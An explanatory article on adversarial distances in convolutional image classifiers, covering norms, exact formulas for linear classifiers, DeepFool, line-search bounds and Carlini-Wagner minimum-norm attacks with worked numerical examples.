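# Adversarial distances in convolutional networks: how they are estimated and how far the estimates can be trusted

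## What is an adversarial distance?

The adversarial distance of an image is the size of the smallest change that makes an image classifier give it another label. An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers of the past decade are convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which pass the picture through a series of layers, many of which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. CNNs do well on ordinary pictures, but Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a change too faint for a person to notice can switch the label. They named the altered pictures adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, an early CNN for photographs, label altered pictures as "ostrich" with an average distortion, over 64 examples, of about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values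 run from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or 0.0039, so the average distortion was less than two steps.

Researchers have since used the size of the smallest such change as a measure for comparing networks, and for comparing classes within the same network.

### Logits and decision boundaries

A network receives a picture as a list of numbers. Papers on adversarial distances often use CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, which can also be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions.

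Each layer of the network multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants called biases, and passes the result through a simple non-linear function. The most common such function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, preserving their order and therefore the label.

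An image's adversarial distance is its distance from the network's decision boundary. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion et al., 2020) defines this boundary as the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. Moving from an input labelled "cat" to one labelled "truck" means crossing the boundary at some point.

### Three ways to measure a change

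The change, δ, is a list with one entry per pixel value, and researchers measure its size with several norms. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The L-infinity norm is the largest entry, ignoring signs, so it limits how far any pixel value moves but not how many move. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute entries, and a change that alters a few pixel values strongly can be small by this measure. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) use L2, L-infinity and a count of altered pixels, but concede that no such norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

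The three norms give very different numbers for the same change. Shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 produces a change with an L-infinity norm of 0.031, an L2 norm of 1.74 and an L1 norm of 96. The usual limits for testing on CIFAR-10, which *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) adopts as reference points, are 8/255 for L-infinity, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1. This shift is exactly at the L-infinity limit, but it is about 3.5 times the L2 limit and 8 times the L1 limit.

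Even when papers use L2, some divide the distance by another quantity, so their figures must be converted before they can be compared with plain L2 distances. Szegedy and colleagues divided by the square root of the number of pixels, so their 0.058 for a small network on handwritten digits (784 pixels) corresponds to an L2 distance of about 1.6. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, divided by the L2 length of the image itself.

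### The minimisation problem

For an image x and a chosen norm, the adversarial distance is the answer to this problem:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) ≠ label(x), with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

The last condition is the pixel-range constraint. Without it, the smallest change might make a pixel darker than black. The constraint rules out some changes, so it can lengthen the distance but never shorten it.

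The targeted distance fixes the new label in advance. For a chosen class t, other than the present one:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to label(x + δ) = t, with every value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

Szegedy and colleagues stated the targeted problem using L2 distance and requiring pixel values to stay within their allowed range. The adversarial distance is the smallest of the targeted distances, because the nearest point with a different label is also the nearest point with that particular label. Carlini and Wagner use this relation when they describe an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every target and keeping the closest result.

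Here, an input exactly on the boundary, where two labels tie, counts as having reached the new label. Otherwise the minimum distance could be approached but never attained. Definitions also differ for images that the network misclassifies before any perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance to a change in the network's own label, so a misclassified image still has a positive distance. Scionis and colleagues measure the distance to any label other than the correct one, so the same image has distance zero. Averages over a class will differ between these two definitions unless misclassified images are left out.

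The word "targeted" is also used more loosely. When Scionis and colleagues run an attack in targeted mode, they steer the search towards a class but accept any wrong label. This is a way of finding the adversarial distance, and the result may give no information about the targeted distance to that class.

### Distance against robust accuracy

Most published tests of robustness instead report robust accuracy, the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under every change up to a fixed size, called the budget. If misclassified images are taken to have a distance of zero, robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of images whose adversarial distance exceeds ε. Robust accuracy at a single budget is not enough to recover the distances.

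In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) compare two hypothetical networks. One withstands every change up to just below the budget on every image, and the other withstands no change at all. Both have 0% robust accuracy, but their mean adversarial distances differ greatly.

The problem also occurs in real networks. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, compared small CNNs trained in different ways on CIFAR-10. With an L-infinity budget of 1/255, a network with adversarial training (training on perturbed images) had an error of 38%, against 43% for one trained with a robust loss function. At 4/255 the order was reversed, with errors of 68% and 57%, and at 8/255 the gap widened to 92% against 73%. Which network is more robust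 therefore depends on the budget, and all three budgets are ordinary ones. Yet of 22 papers on robustness that Risse and colleagues collected from three large conferences, 12 gave results for only one budget. The error figures may be too low because they come from attacks, which can miss adversarial examples, but a few missed examples are unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

The effect persists in newer networks. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 defences by robust accuracy at several L2 budgets, and 17 of them moved at least five places across the range.

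The remedy is to plot robust accuracy for all budgets, which gives the robustness curve. The curve falls from ordinary accuracy at budget zero to zero, dropping at each budget that equals some image's distance. The area under it equals the mean distance, again with misclassified images counted as zero. The mean also loses information. In a toy example by Risse and colleagues, one classifier has all its points at a moderate distance from the boundary, while the other has half of them very close and half far away, and no single summary describes both fairly. The fullest record is the list of distances for individual images, which averages and shares summarize.

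### The exact distance for a linear classifier

The distance can be written as a formula for one kind of classifier, the linear classifier. It has no hidden layers, and each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a bias: fᵢ(x) = wᵢ·x + bᵢ. Linear classifiers also have adversarial examples. Among the digit classifiers that Szegedy and colleagues tested, a linear one needed an average distortion of 0.062, hardly more than the 0.058 for a network with two hidden layers.

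Let i be the current label and j any other class. Their logits are equal on a hyperplane, the pairwise boundary between i and j. Let v = wᵢ − wⱼ be the difference between their weights and g = fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) the logit gap, which is positive. Adding δ to x changes the gap by v·δ. To reach the boundary, δ must reduce the gap to zero, so v·δ = −g.

The shortest δ that reaches the hyperplane has length g/‖v‖₂. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of v·δ is at most ‖v‖₂ times ‖δ‖₂, so ‖δ‖₂ is at least g/‖v‖₂. The change δ = −g·v/‖v‖₂², which is perpendicular to the hyperplane, has exactly this length. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build their attack on this formula, and *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) includes the same statement as a lemma.

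For the other norms only the denominator changes:

distance to the pairwise boundary = logit gap / dual norm of (wᵢ − wⱼ)

The dual norm measures how much a change of size one can alter the gap. L2 is its own dual. Under L-infinity, every pixel value may move by the same amount, each in its most harmful direction, so the effects add up and the dual norm is L1. Under L1, the most harmful change concentrates on the pixel value with the largest weight difference, so the dual norm is L-infinity. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) gives the rule as 1/p + 1/q = 1, where Lp is the norm of the change and Lq is its dual.

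The formula also shows why distances in image space can be small. If all 3,072 weight differences have magnitude 0.01 and the logit gap is 1, the L1 norm of the weight difference is 30.7, and an L-infinity change of 0.033, or about 8/255, closes the gap.

With more than two classes, the adversarial distance of a linear classifier is the smallest of the pairwise distances, as long as the limits on pixel values don't exclude the nearest boundary point. The region with label i is a polyhedron, and a point moving away from x keeps label i until it reaches a face.

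### An example with three classes

For example, a linear classifier with three classes and no biases receives a two-pixel image, x = (2, 1), with no limits on the pixel values. Its weights are (2, 0) for class 1, (1.5, 0) for class 2 and (−1, 2) for class 3. The logits are 4, 3 and 0, so the label is class 1 and the runner-up is class 2. Softmax gives class 3 a probability of 1.3%.

For class 2, the gap is 1 and the weight difference is (0.5, 0), with L2 length 0.5, so the distance to the pairwise boundary is 1/0.5 = 2.0. For class 3, the gap is 4 and the weight difference is (3, −2), with length 3.61, so the distance is 4/3.61 = 1.11. Class 3 has the lowest logit but is the nearest class, because its gap is four times as wide as class 2's but closes about seven times as fast. Logit gaps and probabilities therefore cannot be used in place of distances. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises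 the probability of class 1 from 72% to above 99.9% but leaves every distance unchanged.

The closest point to x on the boundary between classes 1 and 2 is (0, 1), where both logits are 0. But the logit of class 3 there is 2, so the label is class 3. For the label to be class 2, its logit must be at least as large as the other two, which requires the first pixel to be at most 0 and the second to be at most 1.25 times the first. The closest such point to x is (0, 0), so the targeted distance for class 2 is √5 ≈ 2.24.

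| Norm | Pairwise boundary with class 2 | Pairwise boundary with class 3 | Targeted distance to class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 |
| L2 | 2.00 | 1.11 | 2.24 |
| L-infinity | 2.00 | 0.80 | 2.00 |

The difference disappears in L-infinity, because the second pixel can move by 1 without increasing the distance while the first moves by 2. The difference is largest in L1. For class 3, the pairwise and targeted distances are equal in all three norms.

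The targeted distance is never smaller than the pairwise one, since an input with label j must have a logit for j at least as large as its logit for i. The two are easy to confuse, partly because "boundary" has two meanings in the literature. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines the boundary between i and j as all inputs where those two logits are equal, regardless of the other logits. By that definition, (0, 1) lies on the boundary between classes 1 and 2, but it is not on any decision boundary as Mickisch and colleagues define it, because they require the tied classes to be the top two.

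Pixel limits can make a label unreachable. If both pixels had to stay between 0.5 and 2, no permitted change would reach the boundary with class 2. When the pixel range and the hyperplane do not meet, Croce and Hein's attack moves to the permitted point closest to the hyperplane.

### Upper and lower bounds

Where no formula exists, one can still bound the distance from above and below. An attack, which is an algorithm that searches for a label-changing perturbation, gives an upper bound. If it finds a perturbation of L2 length 0.4, the adversarial distance is at most 0.4, and anyone can check this by running the network once on the altered image. Siedel and colleagues stress that the upper bound is valid however loose it is.

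A lower bound is a distance below which no perturbation causes a misclassification. Proving one requires an argument that covers all smaller perturbations, an approach Carlini and Wagner judged sound but substantially harder in practice. If an attack searches up to 0.3 and finds nothing, this does not establish a lower bound of 0.3, because the search may have missed an adversarial example.

The example with three classes shows both an upper and a lower bound. The point (−0.1, −0.2) is labelled class 2 and lies 2.42 from x, so the targeted distance is at most 2.42. The pairwise formula gives a lower bound of 2.0. The true distance is 2.24.

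Upper bounds are hard to compare with each other. Suppose an attack returns 0.20 for a cat and 0.30 for a truck. Both values are upper bounds, so if the attack did poorly on the truck, the truck's true distance may be 0.15, which could be smaller than the cat's. Any ranking of classes by measured distance has this basic problem.

Such rankings usually take one of two forms. A class profile lists the average or median adversarial distance of the images in each class. For CIFAR-10, it has ten entries. A low entry means that images of that class tend to lie close to some boundary, whichever class is on the other side.

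A source-target matrix is a table of average targeted distances, with a row for each starting class and a column for each target class. Images from the same class can have different nearest classes, so the average adversarial distance of a class is at most the smallest entry in its row.

### Why a convolutional network has no such formula

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018) explains that a CNN with ReLU is piecewise linear. Its convolutional and fully connected layers are linear maps plus biases, and ReLU either leaves a neuron's value unchanged or sets it to zero. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the whole network is a single linear classifier. The input space is therefore divided into regions with flat sides, each with its own weights and biases, and the distance formula applies inside each region.

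The local formula can be wrong when the shortest way to the boundary leaves the region. For example, suppose a network has one pixel, which starts at value 0, and its logit gap at pixel value z is 2 − z − 3·max(0, z − 1). Near the starting point the gap shrinks by 1 per unit, so the formula gives a distance of 2. But at z = 1 a neuron switches on and the gap begins to shrink four times as fast, reaching zero at z = 1.25. If the last term were +0.5·max(0, z − 1) instead, the gap would not reach zero until z = 3. The formula's estimate can therefore be too high or too low, and you can't tell which from the starting point alone.

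One could in principle find the nearest boundary point in every region and keep the smallest distance. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) gives a simple upper bound of 2ⁿ regions for a network with n hidden neurons. With 10,000 neurons, a modest number for a CNN, that bound has 3,011 digits. Most of those on-off patterns may never occur, but the maximum number of regions still grows exponentially with depth, according to *On the Number of Regions of Piecewise Linear Neural Networks* (2022).

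The pieces of boundary also do not line up into anything like a single plane, and networks that use smooth functions in place of ReLU have no flat pieces at all. Paiton and colleagues measured the curvature at 50 boundary points of CIFAR-10 networks and found that at every point the boundary bends towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. Adversarial training reduced the curvature but did not remove it. With such a boundary, the set of inputs that share a label is no longer a polyhedron, and a search that goes downhill from the image can settle on a boundary point that is closest only in its own neighbourhood. Croce and Hein state that finding the exact distance is NP-hard for any non-trivial classifier, so for a large network it has to be estimated by search.

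## How good is a distance computed from a linear approximation?

The exact distance formula for a linear classifier also gives an estimate for a CNN, because close to a given image the network behaves roughly like a linear classifier whose weights are the gradients of the network's logits. The gradient of a logit is the list of its slopes, one for each pixel value. Software computes it in one backward pass through the network, so the estimate takes very little computation. The estimate's error depends on how much the slopes change between the image and the boundary, and for CNNs the measured errors are large.

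### The one-step estimate

Let k be the label of image x and j any other class, and write gⱼ(x) = fₖ(x) − fⱼ(x) for the logit gap. The one-step estimate of the L2 distance is

minimum over j of gⱼ(x) / ‖∇gⱼ(x)‖₂

where ∇gⱼ(x) is the gradient of the gap at the image. For L-infinity or L1, the dual norm replaces the L2 norm in the denominator, just as it does for a linear classifier. Mickisch and colleagues mention one use of this estimate: Jiang and co-workers computed it for training images in order to predict how much worse a network would do on new ones.

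A distance computed from a linear approximation is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. The formula doesn't produce an altered image with a new label, which would establish an upper bound, and its result can be too high or too low. For both versions of the one-pixel network described earlier, it gives 2, while the true distances are 1.25 and 3.

### DeepFool

DeepFool, the attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, repeats the one-step calculation until the label changes. It starts at x₀ = x and works as follows:

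1. At the current point xᵢ, compute all the logits and their gradients. For each class j other than the original label k, take the gap gⱼ = fₖ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xᵢ) and the gradient difference wⱼ = ∇fⱼ(xᵢ) − ∇fₖ(xᵢ).
2. Find the class l with the smallest gⱼ / ‖wⱼ‖₂. Its linearised boundary is the nearest one.
3. Step onto that boundary: xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ + (g_l / ‖w_l‖₂²) · w_l.
4. If the label is still k, go back to the beginning with the new point. Otherwise add up all the steps to get the perturbation δ.

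With only two classes, the L2 procedure is Newton's method for finding a zero of the gap, but with more classes, the class l can change between steps. For L-infinity, each step moves every pixel value by the same amount, g_l / ‖w_l‖₁, up or down according to the sign of the corresponding entry of w_l. In practice the points often converge to the boundary without crossing it, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02.

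Since DeepFool ends at an image with a different label, the length of its perturbation is an upper bound on the adversarial distance. However, the original algorithm does not keep pixel values between 0 and 1. If the altered image leaves that range, the length is an upper bound only on the distance without the pixel-range constraint.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the earlier method of Szegedy and colleagues and with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of fixed size in every pixel. On a CIFAR-10 network called Network in Network, the average perturbation, divided by the length of the image, was 0.023 for DeepFool, 0.024 for Szegedy's method and 0.12 for the fast gradient sign method. DeepFool took about a second per image and Szegedy's method more than 50. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network the figures were 0.030, 0.039 and 0.13. The comparison puts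 the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage, because they chose one step size for the whole data set, large enough to change 90% of the labels, so many images got a larger perturbation than they needed. DeepFool's shorter perturbations show only that it overestimates the distance less than the other methods do. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and give no guarantee that it finds the smallest perturbation.

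Even so, researchers often use DeepFool's output in place of the true distance. Mickisch and colleagues used it to track the average distance during training. When DeepFool failed on an image, they added random noise to the image and tried again. They found that the average distance fell after the first pass through the training data. If the shape of the boundary changes during training, DeepFool's overestimate may change too, so part of such a trend could come from the attack.

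### Why DeepFool need not end at the nearest boundary point

DeepFool can overestimate the distance by stepping too far. In the version of the one-pixel network whose gap closes faster beyond z = 1, the first step goes from 0 to 2. The label has already changed at 2, so the algorithm stops and returns 2.0, or 2.04 after the final multiplication, although the true distance is 1.25. DeepFool does not include bisection, which would have found the right value by repeatedly halving the interval between 0 and 2 and keeping the half where the label changes.

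DeepFool can also end at a boundary point that is not the nearest one to the original image. Each step takes the shortest path from the current point to a linearised boundary, without reference to the original image. At the nearest boundary point, the line from the image meets the boundary at a right angle, but at DeepFool's end point it may not.

For example, a classifier with two classes and two pixels, a and b, might have the logit gap a² + 4b² − 4, with no limits on the pixel values. Its decision boundary is an ellipse around the origin. The image is the point (3, 2), which lies outside the ellipse, and every point inside has the other label. At the image, the gap is 21 and its gradient is (6, 16), which has length 17.1.

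The one-step estimate is 21/17.1 = 1.23. DeepFool takes a first step of that length to (2.57, 0.85), where the gap is still 5.5. The gradient has a different direction there, so the second step changes direction too and ends at (2.18, 0.34). After four steps the gap is below 0.001 and the point is (1.96, 0.20), at a distance of 2.08 from the image. The nearest point of the ellipse is (1.73, 0.51), at a distance of 1.96. DeepFool's result is therefore 6% too high before the final multiplication and 8% too high after it, whereas the one-step estimate is 37% too low.

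An alternative is to follow the first direction in a straight line until the label changes. In this example, that fails because the line misses the ellipse.

### Wrong length, better direction

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, measured separately how well the gradient predicts the length and the direction of the shortest path to the decision boundary. For each image, they used general-purpose optimisation software to search for the closest boundary point, then compared its distance with the one-step estimate. The estimate was too small by a factor of about 2 for distances below 0.01, and by a larger factor, sometimes 20 or more, for larger distances.

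They then followed the gradient's direction until the two classes tied. The distance to that point averaged 1.06 times the shortest distance they had found. So the linear approximation's direction was much more useful than its distance estimate. The gap between the two classes' scores kept shrinking along that direction, but far more slowly than its slope at the image had suggested. But for 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary.

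The 6% can be this small even though Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also found large angles between the gradient's direction and the direction of the closest point, with the angles tending to grow with distance. If the boundary is flat and the direction is wrong by an angle θ, the path is longer by a factor of 1/cos θ, so an error of 19 degrees lengthens it by only 6%.

The experiment used a fully connected network, not a convolutional one. It had 12 hidden layers and distinguished ships from planes in CIFAR-10 with 84% accuracy. Its inputs were 200 wavelet coefficients, which summarise the coarse and fine patterns in a picture, instead of 3,072 pixel values. It used a smooth S-shaped activation function instead of ReLU. The researchers also did not prove that the points they found were the closest. Different optimisation algorithms nearly always reached the same point, and one group of algorithms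 found a closer one in fewer than 5% of images. This is good evidence in 200 dimensions, where the researchers say the search is easier. But if any of the reference distances were too long, the gradient's direction did worse than the figure of 1.06 implies.

Searching along a line can also improve the result of another attack. In one example, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary ran an attack that makes the wrong label as likely as possible within an L2 distance of 0.5. It returned an image at a distance of 0.494, while the closest boundary point they knew of was at 0.178. The directions to these two points differed by only 12.7 degrees, and the line from the original image to the attack's image crossed the boundary long before its end.

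### A bound on the error near the boundary

How wrong can the gradient's direction be? Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2023), in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a bound that holds for images close enough to the boundary. Let d be the true L2 distance, without limits on pixel values, and t the distance to the boundary along the gradient's direction. Since the line ends on the boundary, t is never smaller than d. The theorem states that for any number ρ between √2 and 2 there is a zone around the boundary, of some width σ(ρ), in which

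d ≤ t ≤ ρ · d.

Within the zone, the true distance therefore lies between t/ρ and t, so a single line search gives both a lower and an upper bound.

The proof limits the angle α between the gradient at the image and the gradient at the nearest boundary point. It also limits how bumpy the boundary is. The part of the boundary within a distance d of the nearest point must lie between two parallel planes, each βd away from that point. A line from the image must cover a depth of d + βd to pass the farther plane, and it slants by at most α, so its length is at most (1 + β)d / cos α. Brau and colleagues set β = cos 2α, so the factor multiplying d becomes ρ = 2 cos α. A larger ρ allows a bumpier boundary but less error in the direction, from a flat boundary and an error of up to 45 degrees at ρ = √2 to a bumpy boundary and no error at ρ = 2.

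The theorem assumes that the logit gap, as a function of the image, has derivatives of every order, is positive everywhere outside some large ball (so the boundary does not extend to infinity), and has a gradient that vanishes nowhere on the boundary. Brau and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold in general. For example, a ReLU network is not smooth, because it has a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. They argue that such a network can be treated as an approximation of a smooth function that meets the conditions, but the guarantee then applies to the smooth function rather than to the network itself.

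The guaranteed width of the zone is proportional to the smallest gradient near the boundary divided by the largest second derivative, which measures how fast the gradient can change. For a linear classifier, the second derivative is zero and the zone is infinitely wide. If the gradient is nearly zero somewhere near the boundary, the guaranteed zone almost disappears. The guaranteed zone is widest for ρ ≈ 1.46. In practice, nobody can work out the width for a large network, because that would require knowing every place where its gradient vanishes.

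Brau and colleagues therefore estimated the width from data. They took a random 60% of the test images, looked for those where t exceeded 1.46 times the reference distance, and used the smallest reference distance among them as the width. A different sample could include an image that breaks the rule at a smaller distance. This happened on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, where an attack found one image inside the supposed zone whose distance was below t/1.46. Across four data sets, the lower bound failed for 0.12% to 0.54% of the images in the zone. The bound is a very reliable rule of thumb inside the zone, but it is not guaranteed to hold for any particular image.

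The zone is also small. For the CIFAR-10 network it was 0.13 wide, while the images in the comparison had an average reference distance of 0.28. Only about 16% of these images lay inside the zone, and on the other three data sets the share was between 11% and 14%.

### Measured errors in convolutional networks

Brau and colleagues tried two ways of choosing the line along which to search for a boundary. Their Closest Boundary strategy computes a separate gradient for each other class, follows each line to the boundary between that class and the predicted one, and keeps the shortest distance. Their Fast Outer Boundary strategy uses only the gradient for the class with the second-highest logit at the image and follows that line until the predicted class changes.

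This shortcut can overestimate the distance, as in the example with three classes, where the runner-up was class 2 but the nearest class was class 3. Closest Boundary gives the exact distance, 1.11. Fast Outer Boundary moves straight towards class 2 and reaches class 3 at a distance of 1.33, which is 20% too far, even though the classifier is linear.

The experiments used four CNNs: two small LeNet-type networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and Fashion-MNIST, a 32-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, and a compact network for German traffic signs. As the reference distance, Brau and colleagues took the smallest distance found by three attacks, including DeepFool. The slowest attack evaluated the network 30,000 to 50,000 times per image. The overestimates in the table are calculated from the published averages. The true overestimates are at least as large, because the reference distance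 is itself only an upper bound.

| Data set | Line search, runner-up only | Line search, every class | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 78% | 51% | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 71% | 22% |
| Traffic signs | 84% | 38% | 26% |

The averages include only correctly classified images with a reference distance below 2.0 for MNIST and traffic signs and below 0.5 for the other two datasets. Brau and colleagues chose these limits to focus on the region near the decision boundary.

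Yousefzadeh and O'Leary did essentially the same line search over every class when they followed the gradient's direction. They reported an average excess of 6%, compared with 25% to 71% here. The networks differ in convolutional layers, number of inputs, number of classes and type of non-linear function, so one can't tell which difference matters, but the low figure does not carry over to CNNs in general.

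DeepFool did better than either line search on three of the four data sets, so computing the gradient afresh at each step usually helps. DeepFool needed only two or three evaluations per class. But on MNIST the line search over every class did better, perhaps because it ends with a bisection and DeepFool does not. The line search was accurate close to the boundary, though at larger distances DeepFool's estimates were closer to the reference.

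### Curvature of the boundary

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, offer some explanation of why linear approximations work as well as they do. They measured the curvature of the boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images for two CNNs, LeNet and Network in Network. To define curvature in a direction v along the boundary, cut the boundary with the plane that contains v and the perpendicular to the boundary. The cut is a curve, and its curvature is the inverse of the radius of the circle that fits it best. As a formula, it is

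κ = vᵀHv / (‖v‖₂² · ‖∇g‖₂)

where H is the table of second derivatives of the gap g. In most directions κ was close to zero, and in a few it was considerable.

A step that misses the nearest point does little harm if the boundary is flat in the direction of the miss, but if the boundary is curved in that direction, the harm depends on how far away the image is. If the region with the other label is a ball of radius R and the image is a distance d from its surface, a straight line from the image misses the ball when its direction is wrong by more than arcsin(R/(R + d)). That angle is 65 degrees for d = R/10, 30 degrees for d = R, and only 5 degrees for d = 10R. In the example with the ellipse, the first gradient is wrong by 20 degrees. With a flat boundary, this error would have added about 6% to the distance, but the ellipse is curved enough for the line to miss it.

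A linear approximation should work when the distance is short compared with the boundary's radius of curvature, which fits the results of Brau and colleagues. The boundary curves in only a few directions, but Fawzi and colleagues found that different images share these directions and that the networks are most vulnerable to perturbations along them. An attack is therefore likely to move in the directions where the boundary curves.

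Flatness at one point also doesn't extend very far. If the boundary were a single plane, a straight line between two boundary points would stay on it, and the scores of the two classes would stay equal. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drew such lines between the boundary points of different images, and the scores became clearly unequal along most of the lines they show.

The one-step estimate can be wrong even when the boundary has no curvature. The boundary of the one-pixel network is a single point, yet the estimate is off by 60% in one version of the network and by a third in the other. The error depends on how the slope of the gap changes on the way to the boundary, so a network with a nearly flat boundary can still give very poor one-step estimates. In that case one would expect a good direction and a bad length, which is what Yousefzadeh and O'Leary measured.

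### Distances in the last feature layer

The linear formula is exact at the last layer of a CNN. This layer receives a list of numbers, called features, from the layers before it and computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features plus a bias. This makes it a linear classifier of the features, so the distance from a feature list to the boundary between two classes is again the logit gap divided by the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

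*Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (Liu and Qin, 2024) uses this formula to recognise pictures that belong to none of the classes a network has learned, because the features of such pictures tend to lie closer to the boundaries. Liu and Qin prove that the formula gives a lower bound on the targeted distance in feature space and is exact for the nearest class, as it is for any linear classifier.

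They also checked the formula on a CIFAR-10 network against a targeted Carlini–Wagner attack that altered the features directly. The attack gives an upper bound on the true feature distance and the formula gives a lower bound, and the two differed by less than 1.5%. The attack took almost a second per image and class, while the formula added no measurable time to the 0.53 milliseconds that the network needed to classify an image.

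This accuracy applies to distances between feature lists but not to distances between images, because the layers before the last one stretch the space of images by different amounts in different places. For example, a cat image might be 2 from the boundary in feature space and a truck image 1. If a small change to the pixels moves the cat's features ten times as far as the pixels, and the truck's features only twice as far, the distances in image space are roughly 0.2 and 0.5, so the cat is closer to the boundary than the truck even though its feature distance is larger. The nearest boundary point in feature space may also be one that no image can produce. In many CNNs the features are averages of ReLU outputs and so cannot be negative, but the formula allows negative values.

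Two networks can compute the same logits for every image and still have different feature distances. Multiplying all the features by ten, by changing the layer that produces them, and dividing the weights of the last layer by ten leaves every logit and every adversarial distance unchanged, but makes every feature distance ten times as large. Comparing the feature distances of two networks is therefore meaningless without a common scale. Within a single network the scale is the same for all images, but Liu and Qin found that the average feature distance rises as features move away from the mean of the training features. They divide by the distance to that mean before comparing images, which suits their detector but does not turn a feature distance into a distance in pixels.

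## How do iterative searches find a closer boundary point?

DeepFool stops at the first altered image that has a new label, even if a closer one exists. A minimum-norm attack keeps searching after the first label change and tries to shorten the perturbation. This is hard because a shorter perturbation is less likely to change the label. The main methods differ in how they balance shortening the perturbation against changing the label.

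All of them return the shortest label-changing perturbation they came across, which is only an upper bound on the adversarial distance.

All of them also follow gradients, so they can end at a local minimum, a boundary point that is closer to the image than nearby boundary points but not the closest overall. Suppose the network assigns another label to two separate regions, one 0.6 from the image and the other 0.9 away in the opposite direction. If the logit gap shrinks faster towards the farther region, a search that starts at the image will probably end at 0.9. Every small move along the boundary from there makes the perturbation longer, so checking nearby points would not reveal that the result is 50% too high.

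### The penalty method

Carlini and Wagner replace the requirement of a new label with a penalty for not having it. For a target class t, their L2 attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest other logit − logit of t, 0).

The penalty f is zero once class t has the highest logit, and the weight c sets the trade-off between a smaller logit gap and a shorter perturbation. The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by writing each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimising over w. It uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable.

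If the logit gap is linear, the attack succeeds only when c is at least 2g/s², where g is the gap at the image and s is its slope in the steepest direction. Up to the boundary, a perturbation of length d in that direction has the objective value d² + c(g − sd), which is lowest at d = cs/2. If cs/2 is less than the true distance g/s, the search stops before the boundary and the label doesn't change. For every c above the threshold, the minimum lies exactly on the boundary. For class 3 in the earlier three-class example, g is 4 and s² is 13, so c must be at least 0.62.

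The threshold varies from image to image. In *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018), Rony, Hafemann and colleagues ran the attack on handwritten digits and found that the best values of c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵, a factor of more than 65,000. Adversarially trained networks often needed a larger c, which fits the formula if such training makes the slopes smaller.

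The attack therefore does a binary search over c, raising it after a failure and lowering it after a success. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) describes a version that runs the whole optimisation for one value of c, keeps the result if it has the target label and is closer to the original input than the best so far, and then updates c. The search stops after trying a fixed number of values or when c passes an upper limit.

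In a CNN, a very large c makes the first steps follow whichever direction closes the logit gap fastest, with almost no regard for length, and the search can end at a poor local minimum. Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest c that works. On handwritten digits, this choice gave a distance within 5% of the one for the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. If the logit gap were linear, every c above the threshold would give the same distance, so these differences come from the network's non-linearity or from the optimiser. The differences are measured against the attack's own best result, so the true overestimate may be larger.

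The form of the penalty also matters. Carlini and Wagner tried seven, and the quality of the results differed by a factor of three between the best and the worst. The worst was cross-entropy, which most classifiers minimise in training and which was common in earlier attacks. Its average slope was about 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, so a weight large enough to start the search is far too large by the end. Logits change almost linearly between the image and the adversarial example, so a penalty based on them can use one weight for the whole search.

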